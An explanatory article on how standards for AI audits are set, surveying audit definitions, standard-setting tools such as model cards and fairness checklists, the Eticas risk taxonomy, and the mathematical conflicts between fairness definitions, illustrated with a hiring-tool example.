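# Tools for setting standards against which AI systems are audited, and their limits

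## What is a standard in an AI audit?

An audit is an independent check of an organisation's records, products or conduct against stated requirements. Accountants check company accounts against accounting standards, and inspectors in the United States check organic farms against a federal standard. Over roughly the last decade, researchers, journalists, regulators and consulting firms have also audited artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including software that ranks job applicants, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, recognises faces or recommends videos. Some laws now require such audits. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, whose final rule took effect in July 2023, requires an independent "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion.

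Most auditors outside AI work from an existing standard, as a farm inspector does with the federal standard. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) compared audit systems in fields including finance, environmental protection, transport and health care, and found that nearly all had specific standards and rules to fix the scope of the audit. For the most capable general-purpose AI models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found no set of audit criteria that was universally accepted or detailed enough. Someone therefore has to say what an AI system ought to do before anyone can audit it.

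Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target via an evaluation of articulated expectations", done for accountability, meaning that somebody has to answer for the result. The definition excludes tests that engineers run on their own product, because these are not independent. It also excludes studies of a hypothetical model that researchers trained for the study, because the model is not an identified target, and papers that measure fairness in the abstract, with no consequence for anyone in view, because they do not aim at accountability.

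Standards supply the "articulated expectations". Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications, 500 from men and 500 from women. A screening tool bought from a software vendor scores each application and forwards the best-scoring ones to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview. It forwards 100 men and 75 women, or 20 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women. These percentages are measurements, and nobody can tell from them alone whether the tool has done something wrong. Someone must also have set a standard for how far apart they may be.

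Researchers disagree about how official the expectation must be. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes audits as checks of compliance with "predefined standards, regulations, or ethical guidelines". Birhane and colleagues require less. In their view, a journalist who states what equal treatment would look like and then tests for it has done an audit. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but note that it is not conventionally considered auditing. On any of these views, an audit differs from an impact assessment, which may end in an open list of risks. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an audit has to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

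### The order of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide the work into four stages, though not every audit goes through all of them. In *harms discovery*, the auditor works out what could go wrong and for whom, for instance by collecting complaints from rejected applicants. In *standards identification*, the auditor names the expectations the tool has to meet, such as forwarding women and men at similar rates. *Performance analysis* is the testing itself. In *communication and advocacy*, the auditor brings the result to people who can act on it, such as the employer, a regulator or the public. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which surveys the tools available to auditors, divides the work into seven stages, mainly because it treats access to data as separate work.

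Skipping standards identification weakens the later stages of an audit. Testers, for example, do not know what to look for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested commercial face recognition since 2002, but according to Raji and colleagues, its regular tests did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups until 2019. NIST began measuring these differences only after Gender Shades, an outside audit of commercial face-analysis software, had drawn attention to them. It then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

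The verdict also becomes less reliable, because an auditor who sees the 20 and the 15 percent before deciding how large a gap is tolerable can choose a limit that suits the client. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences. The auditor writes down the questions, the metrics and the conditions for success before seeing any results.

Without an agreed standard, readers cannot tell what an audit means. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, collects industry complaints about this. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that, without a generally accepted body of standards, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings give. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini add in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that outsiders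 can hardly verify a company's claim that its product has passed an audit while audits remain poorly defined. An auditor at a civil-society organisation asked "What are we auditing for?" in an interview with Ojewale and colleagues, and said the spread of audit language into policy was making people there nervous.

Published answers to this question vary widely. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits that look beyond the AI model to the system around it. The publications assessed 33 different qualities using more than 28 approaches, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. About two thirds proposed a method rather than applying one, so the variation partly reflects how young the field is.

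### Standards for systems and standards for auditors

The word "standard" can refer to two kinds of document. A *system standard* specifies what the AI system, or the organisation behind it, should do. An *audit-method standard* specifies how an auditor must carry out and report the audit. Finance has both. Accounting standards govern how a company presents its accounts, while auditing standards, such as the American AS 1105 on audit evidence, govern how the auditor checks them.

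Some audit-method standards for AI already exist. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, specifies who may audit and certify an organisation's system for managing AI. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of advanced models, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Neither standard specifies how many women a screening tool should forward, so an accredited auditor can follow every such rule and still hold the tool to an expectation that almost any tool would meet.

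Standards for audit methods can also leave parts of the method unspecified. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditor's impartiality but not how strong the evidence must be, and that Local Law 144's definition of an independent auditor has the same gap. Few auditors work to a common method. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey of 152 practitioners, only 7 percent used a standardised framework for their whole audit protocol.

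Which expectations get written down depends partly on who the auditor is. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor *internal* if it has a contractual relationship with the organisation under audit and *external* if it has none, so a consulting firm that the vendor hires is internal. Lam and colleagues, however, count an outside firm paid by the vendor as external, provided that rigorous safeguards protect it from conflicts of interest. Birhane and colleagues list BABL AI, which audits hiring tools under the New York law, among the providers of internal audits, while Lam and colleagues, who work there, call the same kind of audit external. "Third-party audit" is no clearer, since some writers use it for any hired outsider and others only for people with no tie to the company. Asking who chose the auditor, who pays and who grants access is safer than relying on these labels.

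Internal auditors, in the contract sense, typically test whether a system meets the expectations of the company or its industry. External auditors start from the concerns of the people they represent or write for. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software. Its developers attend to what police forces want, while residents of the neighbourhoods where officers use it may expect something quite different.

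### Five steps from principle to evidence

An auditor cannot tell from a general aim such as fairness when to fail a system. Getting from the aim to a verdict takes five steps, and the screening tool can illustrate each.

1. *Principle.* This is the aim in general terms: the tool should treat applicants fairly.
2. *Quality to be measured.* Someone decides what the principle means in this case: women should have about the same chance as men of reaching the recruiter.
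3. *Metric.* A number stands in for the quality. Here it is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group, so 15 percent divided by 20 percent, or 0.75.
4. *Threshold.* Someone fixes the value at which the tool passes or fails, for example 0.8, the figure in the "four-fifths rule" of US employment guidelines.
5. *Evidence.* The auditor obtains material that shows the actual value, such as the employer's log of all 1,000 applications with each applicant's sex and the tool's decision.

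The tool fails on these figures, but the same code would have passed with a threshold of 0.7.

The five steps end with an *audit criterion*, a condition that the system must meet. Lam and colleagues require that auditors be able to form an unambiguous opinion on it from evidence they can get. "The impact ratio for women shall be at least 0.8 over the last twelve months of applications" qualifies, but "The tool shall be fair" is too vague. A criterion need not contain a number. Among those that Lam and colleagues derived for the New York law, one requires the audited company to have somebody accountable for the risk of unequal outcomes, and another requires it to disclose the impact ratios, however low they are.

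Each step involves a choice. Turning a quality into a metric is called *operationalisation*, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces many of the known harms of automated systems to it. Qualities such as fairness or a teacher's effectiveness cannot be observed directly, so people infer them from things they can observe, and the inference rests on assumptions. One of the paper's examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. This assumed that each window contained one month's pay, but someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefit as a result.

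The same thing can happen inside the screening tool. Suppose its vendor wants it to find good employees and treats past salary as the sign of a good one. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) explains that this choice builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of employee quality. An auditor's metric can go wrong in the same way. The impact ratio depends on what counts as selection, so Lam and colleagues have the auditor ask whether the company should calculate it from interviews or from hires, which can give different results.

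Setting a threshold requires a judgement about how much inequality or risk is acceptable. NTIA observes that technical standards bodies hesitate to make such judgements and often publish ways to measure a risk without setting a limit on it. A system can therefore comply with such a standard and still pose an unacceptable risk. NTIA also distinguishes requirements, which standards bodies write with "shall", from guidelines, which they write with "should" or "may". An auditor can fail a company for breaking a requirement, but can fail it for departing from a guideline only if a law, a contract or the audit's own terms make that guideline an obligation.

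Other schemes divide the path into slightly different steps. In the VCIO approach, introduced by a group of researchers called the AI Ethics Impact Group, the assessor goes from values to criteria, then to indicators, then to observables, which are the evidence for each indicator, and produces an ethics label. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) notes that a system needs no particular score to receive the label, which only describes how far the system complies with the values. The approach therefore sets no threshold, and each reader of the label has to choose one.

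Expectations in use can fall anywhere along this path. Birhane and colleagues place a set of named principles at one end and a numerical rule, such as the four-fifths rule, at the other. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 frameworks of principles have appeared since 2016, and that they widely agree on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. Companies also use principles in audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors check a product against the company's own declared principles while more formal standards are missing. An auditor who holds the screening tool to such a list can examine everything on it, from privacy to the treatment of disabled applicants, but must first decide on the quality, metric, threshold and evidence for each item. The four-fifths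 rule already sets the quality, metric and threshold, so the auditor only has to collect the evidence, but the result covers only selection rates.

### Contextual harm

A *contextual harm* depends on where, how and on whom people use a system, so examining the system alone cannot reveal it. Most existing measures do not examine that setting. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent targeted the full system.

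Lam and colleagues describe hiring software that splits its list of candidates into pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page. Suppose the vendor has closed the gap in the example, so that the tool now forwards 100 men and 100 women and the impact ratio is 1. If most of the women appear on later pages, the recruiter will still contact mostly men. The same tool with the same scores would not cause this harm at a company where the recruiter reads every page with equal care.

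## What tools help auditors set standards, and do they work?

An auditor writing expectations for the job-screening software can start from hundreds of published tools. A *standard-setting tool* is any document, template, software or procedure that helps people decide and record what a system should do. Ojewale, Steed, Vecchione, Birhane and Raji surveyed the resources available to AI auditors, counted and sorted the standard-setting tools among them, and interviewed people who use them.

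### How the survey worked

The researchers began with a list of 148 tools. They knew 79 from their own work and took the others from interviewees, earlier surveys, government reports and recent conference papers. They sorted the tools into provisional categories, then searched Google in English for each category name together with words such as "audit", "fairness" or "accountability". They kept reading until two pages of results in a row mentioned no specific tool. For each tool, they recorded the audit stage it serves, who made it, its licence and its format.

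They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners, including journalists, government auditors and people at civil-society organisations, startups and large technology companies. They asked which tools the practitioners used, why they had picked them and what they still lacked.

The published counts do not quite agree with one another. The latest version of the paper gives a total of 435 tools in its abstract, and a table in the same version assigns 194 of them to the stage of identifying and managing standards. The running text keeps the figures of an earlier count, with 390 tools in all and 184 for standards, and it breaks the standards tools down by kind only for that earlier count. The table gives these numbers:

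| Stage of the audit | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Harms discovery | 45 |
| Standards identification and management | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure (access that the system's operator provides) | 13 |
| Data collection (by the auditors themselves) | 43 |
| Performance analysis | 126 |
| Audit communication | 2 |
| Advocacy | 14 |

The numbers add up to slightly more than 435 because some tools serve several stages. They cover only tools that a careful English-language search can find in public. The authors tried translated queries on search engines such as Baidu and found nothing new, but they think non-Western tools probably exist that their method could not reach. The collection also predates many tools for language models. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has entries from June 2026, including a French program in which a panel of small language models grades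 each of another model's responses against a chosen set of rules.

### Six kinds of standard-setting tool

Ojewale and colleagues divide the standards tools into six kinds, which leave very different amounts of work to the auditor.

*Goal articulation* covers statements of principle and other documents in which an organisation declares what it wants from AI. For example, one of the five principles in the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is that people should be able, where appropriate, to opt out of an automated system and reach a human instead. A company adopts the *Blueprint* by committing to it and has no form to fill in. An auditor could then check whether rejected applicants can get a person to look at their case, but would have to decide alone how fast that person must respond and in which cases a human alternative is appropriate.

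A *self-assessment* is more specific about procedure. Michael Madaio and three co-authors developed Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist with 48 practitioners and presented it in 2020. The checklist covers a system's life from the first idea to changes after launch. A product team using it lists the people the system could affect and the ways it could treat some of them worse. The team chooses its own fairness criteria, tests the system against them and tries to fix the problems it finds. If the team can't fix a problem, it records why and considers abandoning the project.

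If the vendor of the screening software has completed this checklist, the record might show that the team worried about forwarding too few women, chose the impact ratio as its measure with a minimum of 0.8, and got 0.83 in a test before launch. With this record, an auditor can ask for the test results, check that the team set the minimum before running the test, and calculate the same ratio from the employer's log. In this example the log gives 0.75, so the vendor has failed its own criterion. But the checklist contains no numerical limit, so the team could have chosen 0.7 and passed.

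The best-known documentation tool is the Model Card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed in 2019. It is a short report that developers publish with a model. In it, they describe the model's intended uses, the uses they advise against, the groups of people for whom performance may differ, the metrics and decision thresholds, the test data, and the results. They break the results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as older women.

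In a card for the screening software, the vendor might state that it is meant to rank applicants for office jobs, warn against rejecting anyone without human review, and report an impact ratio of 0.85 on its test data. The auditor can check whether any employer ignores the warning. The ratio from the log is 0.75, but the vendor may still have reported its figure honestly, because this employer's applicants may differ from the people in the test data. The card's description of the test data helps the auditor check whether they do.

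The breakdown by combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age, can reveal more. Say that half of the 500 women are over 40, and that the software forwarded 50 of the younger women and 25 of the older ones. Younger women then reach the recruiter at the same 20 percent rate as men overall, while the rate for older women is 10 percent, an impact ratio of 0.5. A vendor who reports these figures has filled in the card correctly. The template has no threshold for deciding whether 0.5 is a failure, so the auditor has to get one from another source.

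*Regulatory awareness* tools, often paid services, help users find the laws that apply to them and follow changes. The International Association of Privacy Professionals runs a worldwide tracker of AI laws and policies, where users can look up which laws are in force or under discussion in a jurisdiction. An auditor of screening software sold in Europe would find the European Union's AI Act, which classes recruitment software as high-risk. The auditor would then have a list of obligations in legal language, and would still have to turn each into something measurable.

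Tools for *methods design* help auditors plan the audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, for example, proposes an internal audit in which auditors first define the scope and map the people involved, then collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. They collect documents using a list of what the developers should have produced. The list includes a model card, so a missing card is itself a finding. The method turns another tool's output into a criterion ("the vendor shall have a complete model card"), but it doesn't specify how many women the software should forward.

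Finally, *participatory standard-setting* involves the people a system affects. In Microsoft's Community Jury, for example, they hear from the developers and deliberate. Jobseekers on such a jury might object to hiring software that treats past salary as a sign of a good employee, and an auditor could then check whether the software uses it.

### What the distribution implies

Of the 184 standards tools in the earlier count, 75 are principle statements or similar documents, 41 are self-assessments and only 6 are participatory methods. The researchers searched harder for scarce kinds of tool, including participatory ones, so careless searching is unlikely to explain why they found only 6. The count of 75 is probably too low, because they put less effort into categories that already had many tools.

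Only 8 percent of the standards tools include code or data, whereas in every other category of the survey most tools do. An auditor using a typical standard-setting tool therefore gets prose, and has to choose the metric, write the calculation and find the evidence. This is not a defect in itself, since accounting standards contain no code either and auditors have worked with them for generations.

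The survey lists software for the calculation under performance analysis. Fairlearn, an open-source package, computes the screening software's impact ratio from a table of its decisions in seconds, but the user has to supply the threshold. An auditor can therefore have a statement of principles and a working fairness package, but nothing that translates the principles into a threshold.

The two sorts of tool also tend to come from different makers. Organisations outside the for-profit sector, mainly nonprofits and government agencies, wrote 77 percent of the principle statements, while very large companies are overrepresented among the makers of the most popular performance-analysis software. Such software gives the aims in those statements a measurable meaning. An auditor short of time will probably choose from the metrics it already offers, in which case its makers help define fairness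 for the audit without having been asked to set a standard.

### What practitioners find lacking

Many of the 35 interviewees wanted more standardisation, even though many tools for setting standards already exist. Some found the existing tools too vague. Principle statements and checklists were usually meant for many kinds of system, more so than the tools for other stages. One interviewee described companies that "really, really struggle" to work out what to do about auditing machine learning at all. This person did not think a template was the right answer, but said it at least gave such companies a place to start, particularly if it included a known framework such as NIST's.

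Others complained that templates and checklists cover many kinds of system but concentrate on fairness. A civil-society auditor wished for guidance on "the non-fairness components of an audit", and another interviewee had to assemble criteria for explainability, privacy and transparency from separate sources, which takes the expertise to know what to look for. An audit of the screening software based on Microsoft's checklist, for example, would examine how it treats women and disabled applicants, but might not establish how long the vendor keeps applicants' data or whether the scores are related to how well people perform once hired.

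The third complaint was about the law. One auditor said that even with a legal benchmark in mind, it was unclear which metrics to use. Another saw a "culture or communications gap" between engineers and the legal and compliance staff. Some auditors had asked regulators for help, and one of these auditors said that half the time there was no one to contact. The same auditor preferred liability insurance to regulation as a way to force companies to engage.

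An interviewee at a large technology company suggested that regulators sort their guidance under "must", "should" and "could". "Must" would cover the legal minimum in non-technical language, "should" would cover precise and feasible ways of complying, and "could" would cover ideal practices for companies that want to do better. For the screening software, the guidance might say that it must not disadvantage women without good reason, that it should have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 over twelve months of applications, and that companies could study which applicants recruiters actually contact.

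The "should" would contain the metrics that engineers now can't find in the law. The drawback for auditors is that the only binding part has no technical detail. An auditor could fail the vendor for unjustified disadvantage, but not for a ratio of 0.75 alone, because the metrics are only a guideline.

Ojewale and colleagues conclude that standards need to cover many qualities, fit the setting and be workable, and that few tools meet all three needs. Microsoft's checklist is workable because practitioners helped to design it, but it covers only fairness. NIST's framework covers safety, security, privacy and more, but its advice on how to evaluate them is general. The auditors' goals are in tension because a form general enough for every auditor to use on every system makes results comparable, but the interviewees called that generality vague.

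A standard that fits its setting must also account for the languages used there. The workshop abstract *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025), which draws on the same interviews and survey, criticises evaluation tools for testing in one language and out of context. Its author built tests in six languages and found that language models' performance varied considerably between languages. If a vendor's screening software uses such a model, a criterion checked only on English applications gives little assurance about applications in other languages.

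### A taxonomy that leads to a grade

A more recent tool, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), is meant to take an auditor from a named risk to a test and a grade. According to the paper, at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk exist, and almost all of them only list risks. All three authors work at Eticas, which sells audits, so they have a commercial interest in other people adopting their vocabulary.

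The taxonomy groups 70 risks into 10 categories, such as privacy and governance. To suit audits, it splits any risk that would need two different test methods and merges risks that auditors would always test together. A comprehensive audit typically covers 10 to 30 of these risks. Each entry separates the risk from its *mechanisms*, the concrete ways it comes about, and the auditor designs a test for each mechanism.

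Galdon Clavell and colleagues trace one risk, the leaking of personal information, from mechanism to metric to test results. One mechanism is disclosure, in which a model receives somebody's personal data during use and later reveals them to another person. The metric is the share of trials in which the data appear in the model's output. They took results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, from DecodingTrust, a public set of tests that used email addresses as the personal data. The model leaked the addresses in 0 percent of trials when its instructions included no example of such a leak, in 51 percent with one example, and in 84 percent with three.

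The paper then uses fixed bands to convert each rate into a severity between 0 and 5. The three severities are 1, 4 and 5. The worst one determines the grade for the risk, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The grade comes with a note that the problem is "systemic", because more than one test had a severity of 3 or above. The paper rejects averaging, and the example supports that choice. The mean of the three rates, 45 percent, would hide the most useful finding, which is that the model's refusals held up without pressure and collapsed after a single example.

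The bands also depend on the mechanism. A disclosure rate has to reach 60 percent for the highest severity, but 30 percent is enough for memorisation, where a model repeats personal data from its training material. The stated reason is that a user who typed in the data has some awareness of the exposure, whereas people whose data were in the training material have none. This is debatable, because the person who typed in an email address may not be its owner. But the reasoning and the numbers are published, so critics can challenge them, which most checklists don't allow to the same extent.

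This holds for only one risk. Eticas publishes definitions for 32 of the 70 risks but almost none of the thresholds. Of the five steps from principle to evidence, it provides the early ones for free and charges for the threshold. The most important entry for the screening software, disparate impact on protected groups, lists four mechanisms: disadvantage where several characteristics combine, barriers for people with disabilities, worse service for some groups, and uneven distribution of opportunities such as jobs. An auditor could draw up a decent test plan from these. But without the grade bands, nobody outside Eticas can work out which grade an impact ratio of 0.75 would get, so a second auditor cannot reproduce the grade.

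The taxonomy's suggested scope for résumé-screening software also has a gap. It covers bias and fairness, privacy, governance, and transparency, but omits reliability, the category that includes whether a system measures what it claims to measure. An auditor who followed the suggestion could grade the software on all four categories without asking whether a high score identifies a good employee. Even under reliability, the taxonomy does not yet provide a test for that question.

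The demonstration shows that the steps from risk to grade can be carried out. However, its leak rates came from a public benchmark rather than a system in use, and the authors call their severity bands a first attempt. It would take a different kind of study to find out whether two audit firms would arrive at the same grade, or whether systems graded E do more damage than systems graded B.

### Whether the tools change anything

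The same doubt applies to the older tools, since a checklist could be popular and pleasant to use without affecting the product. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman et al., 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. It found that most focus on usability, with little attention given to whether a tool changes AI development.

Usability studies test whether people can use a tool and find it helpful. In one careful example, *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), 20 machine-learning practitioners used fairness software in a simulated scenario that required critical decisions. The researchers aimed to produce a rubric for judging such software. This kind of study can reveal a confusing interface or a missing function, but not whether the participants went on to build fairer systems in their jobs.

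A test of effectiveness for the screening software would compare what happens to applicants. A company with twenty product teams could give the fairness checklist to ten of them, chosen at random, and compare the impact ratios of the two groups' products a year later. But few companies have twenty comparable teams, the teams talk to each other, and a company that found no improvement would have little reason to publish the result. Other fields have measured effects despite similar obstacles. Berman and co-authors draw on methods from those fields, and their references include the World Bank's programme for evaluating development projects and the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews evidence on teaching methods for the US Department of Education.

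Without such measurements, the evidence for or against the tools is indirect, and some of it comes from their content. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), Wong, Madaio and Merrill coded 27 AI ethics toolkits for who is meant to do the work and what the work involves. Most of the toolkits present ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists, even when they also call for involving a wider range of people. The toolkits do not address the organisational, labour and political sides of the work.

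This matters because someone has to act on a tool's results. An engineer at the screening vendor may complete the checklist, find a ratio of 0.75 and want to postpone the launch. But if a sales manager decides about launches and has promised delivery by Friday, the launch may go ahead, and the checklist will have worked as designed without helping the applicants. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* is a study of documents, however, and did not follow any team that used a toolkit, so it gives a reason to expect weak effects but does not measure them.

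The development of Microsoft's checklist, in which Madaio also took part, produced more hopeful signs. He and his co-authors concluded from their sessions with practitioners that a checklist could formalise ad hoc efforts and give more influence to individual employees who already press for fairness, since they could point to an unfinished item that the company itself required. They also expected the effect to depend on the organisation's culture. These judgements date from the design of the checklist, before anyone could observe its effects.

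A tool can help an audit even if it never changes a developer's mind. A model card records a claim that an outsider can check, as with the 0.85 that turned out to be 0.75, but only if the outsider can see the card. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of a review of AI ethics tools, reports that nearly all of them are for internal self-assessment and that companies generally don't have to publish the results. The reviewers fear a "checklist mentality" in which companies settle for gestures. Outsiders are more likely to see model cards than checklists, because model cards were designed to be published.

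Tools can also do harm. A vendor that has completed a checklist may rely too much on its certificate and check its logs too little, and its customers may do the same. *Risky Analysis*, a World Privacy Forum report on the tools that governments and international bodies recommend for governing AI, warns that such tools can create false confidence unless somebody measures whether they are effective and accurate. A tool's popularity does not show that it works. Ojewale and colleagues found that the most popular performance-analysis tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Official guidance often suggests tools of this type, although other researchers argue that SHAP's numbers are easily misused and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure is fair. The World Privacy Forum wants those who publish governance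 tools to document, review and audit them, so that unsuitable methods stay out of official guidance.

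## How does a broad principle become a criterion that can be tested?

The choice of metric, data and threshold can reverse the verdict on a system even when everyone agrees about what the system did.

### Four definitions of a fair hiring tool

The screening example has not yet considered whether the applicants were qualified. Suppose 100 candidates each from groups A and B apply, and 50 from A and 20 from B are qualified. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who are qualified, here 50 percent for A and 20 percent for B. These figures come from Napolitano (2026), *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, where the candidates wear blue or red shoes and employers have a history of discriminating against candidates in red shoes.

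Suppose the tool recommends 80 percent of the qualified candidates and 10 percent of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 5 | 8 |
| All recommended | 45 | 24 |

Four common definitions of fairness compare different shares from this table. In the formulas, P(recommended | A) is the share of group A that the tool recommends, and P(recommended | qualified, A) is the share of A's qualified candidates that it recommends.

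- *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates: P(recommended | A) = P(recommended | B). The rates are 45 and 24 percent, so the tool fails.
- *Equal opportunity* requires the tool to find the same share of the qualified candidates: P(recommended | qualified, A) = P(recommended | qualified, B). It finds 40 of 50 and 16 of 20, which is 80 percent both times, and passes.
- *Predictive equality* requires the same rate of mistaken recommendations among the unqualified: P(recommended | unqualified, A) = P(recommended | unqualified, B). The tool recommends 5 of 50 and 8 of 80, or 10 percent, and passes.
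- *Predictive parity* requires a recommendation to be equally reliable: P(qualified | recommended, A) = P(qualified | recommended, B). A recommendation is right in 40 of 45 cases for A (89 percent) and in 16 of 24 for B (67 percent), so the tool fails.

The impact ratio is 0.53 (24 percent divided by 45 percent), far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The vendor can truthfully advertise equal error rates even though people from group B reach the recruiter about half as often as people from the other group.

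### Why the definitions conflict

The tool has not malfunctioned. It wrongly recommends 10 percent of unqualified candidates in both groups, but group A has one unqualified candidate for every qualified one, and group B has four unqualified candidates for every qualified one. The tool therefore makes 40 correct recommendations and 5 mistaken ones in group A, and 16 correct and 8 mistaken ones in group B.

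Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, puts the relation into one equation. Write p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of recommendations that are right. Then, within any group:

share of unqualified recommended = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × share of qualified recommended

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B. If the tool's recommendations are equally reliable in both groups and it finds the same share of qualified people in each, it must recommend unqualified candidates from B at a quarter of the rate at which it recommends unqualified candidates from A.

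Suppose the vendor manages this. The tool still recommends 16 qualified people in B but now wrongly recommends only 2 of the 80 unqualified people, or 2.5 percent. Of its 18 recommendations in B, 16 are right, which is 89 percent, as in A. But predictive equality no longer holds, because unqualified candidates in A are four times as likely to be recommended as those in B. The impact ratio has also dropped, from 0.53 to 0.40.

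Adjusting the tool to meet the four-fifths rule makes it worse by other measures. If the tool keeps recommending 45 people from A, it has to recommend at least 36 from B. Only 20 people in B are qualified, so at least 16 of those 36 recommendations would be wrong. The vendor could instead keep B's recommendations unchanged and cut A's to 30. Then the tool would find at most 60 percent of A's qualified candidates, compared with 80 percent of B's.

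A flawless tool would recommend exactly the 50 and the 20 who are qualified. It would satisfy equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity, but its impact ratio would be 0.40, worse than the flawed tool's.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. *Calibration within groups* means that in each group, for example, about 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 are qualified. *Balance for the positive class* means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* means the same for unqualified people. All three can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

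A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of qualified candidates and x that of unqualified ones. If scores are calibrated, a group's overall average score equals its base rate. For group A this gives 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5, so x = 1 − y. For group B it gives 0.2y + 0.8x = 0.2, so x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means prediction is perfect. The calculation does not depend on where the scores come from, so the same limit applies to a human recruiter and an algorithm.

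The conflict is smaller when the base rates are closer. If 45 of B's candidates were qualified instead of 20, the original error rates would make B's recommendations right 87 percent of the time, and the impact ratio would be 0.92. The tool would then pass on all four definitions under a criterion that tolerates a gap of five percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only where prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

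### Choosing a metric is a value judgement

A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was about which criterion of fairness to use. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 records from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. In these data 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so no adjustment of the cut-off could have satisfied both criteria. COMPAS would therefore have passed an audit that used Northpointe's criterion and failed one that used ProPublica's.

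*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that "you can't have it all" and that changing the algorithm can force difficult choices on the people with a stake in it. The mathematics shows that definitions of fairness conflict, but it does not rank them, because they protect different people.

Equal opportunity protects qualified applicants from being overlooked, while predictive parity concerns how far a recruiter can rely on a recommendation. A recruiter who notices that one in three recommendations from group B is wrong, compared with one in nine from group A, has a reason to discount group B's candidates, including the good ones. Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument for calibration.

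Predictive equality matters far more in bail decisions than in hiring, because a mistaken high-risk rating can keep a person in jail, while a mistaken hiring recommendation gets an unqualified person an interview. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and university admissions, where a law may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

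Official documents leave open which fairness metric to use. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, has separate clauses on demographic parity, equality of opportunity and predictive equality. The draft European standard on bias, as Napolitano describes it, accepts that a system cannot do best on every metric and has the provider pick one and justify it.

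### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal laws against workplace discrimination, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines were still among its regulations in July 2024 (EEOC, 2024). Under them, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the selection procedure disproportionately excludes that group.

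The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A gap small enough to meet the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". Suppose an employer's tool screens 10,000 candidates from each of two groups, A and B, and forwards 20 percent of A and 17 percent of B. The impact ratio is 0.85, which meets the rule, but 300 fewer people from B get through, and chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

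A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. If a tool forwards 5 of 10 candidates from A and 3 of 10 from B, the ratio is 0.6, but forwarding one more candidate from B would raise it to 0.8.

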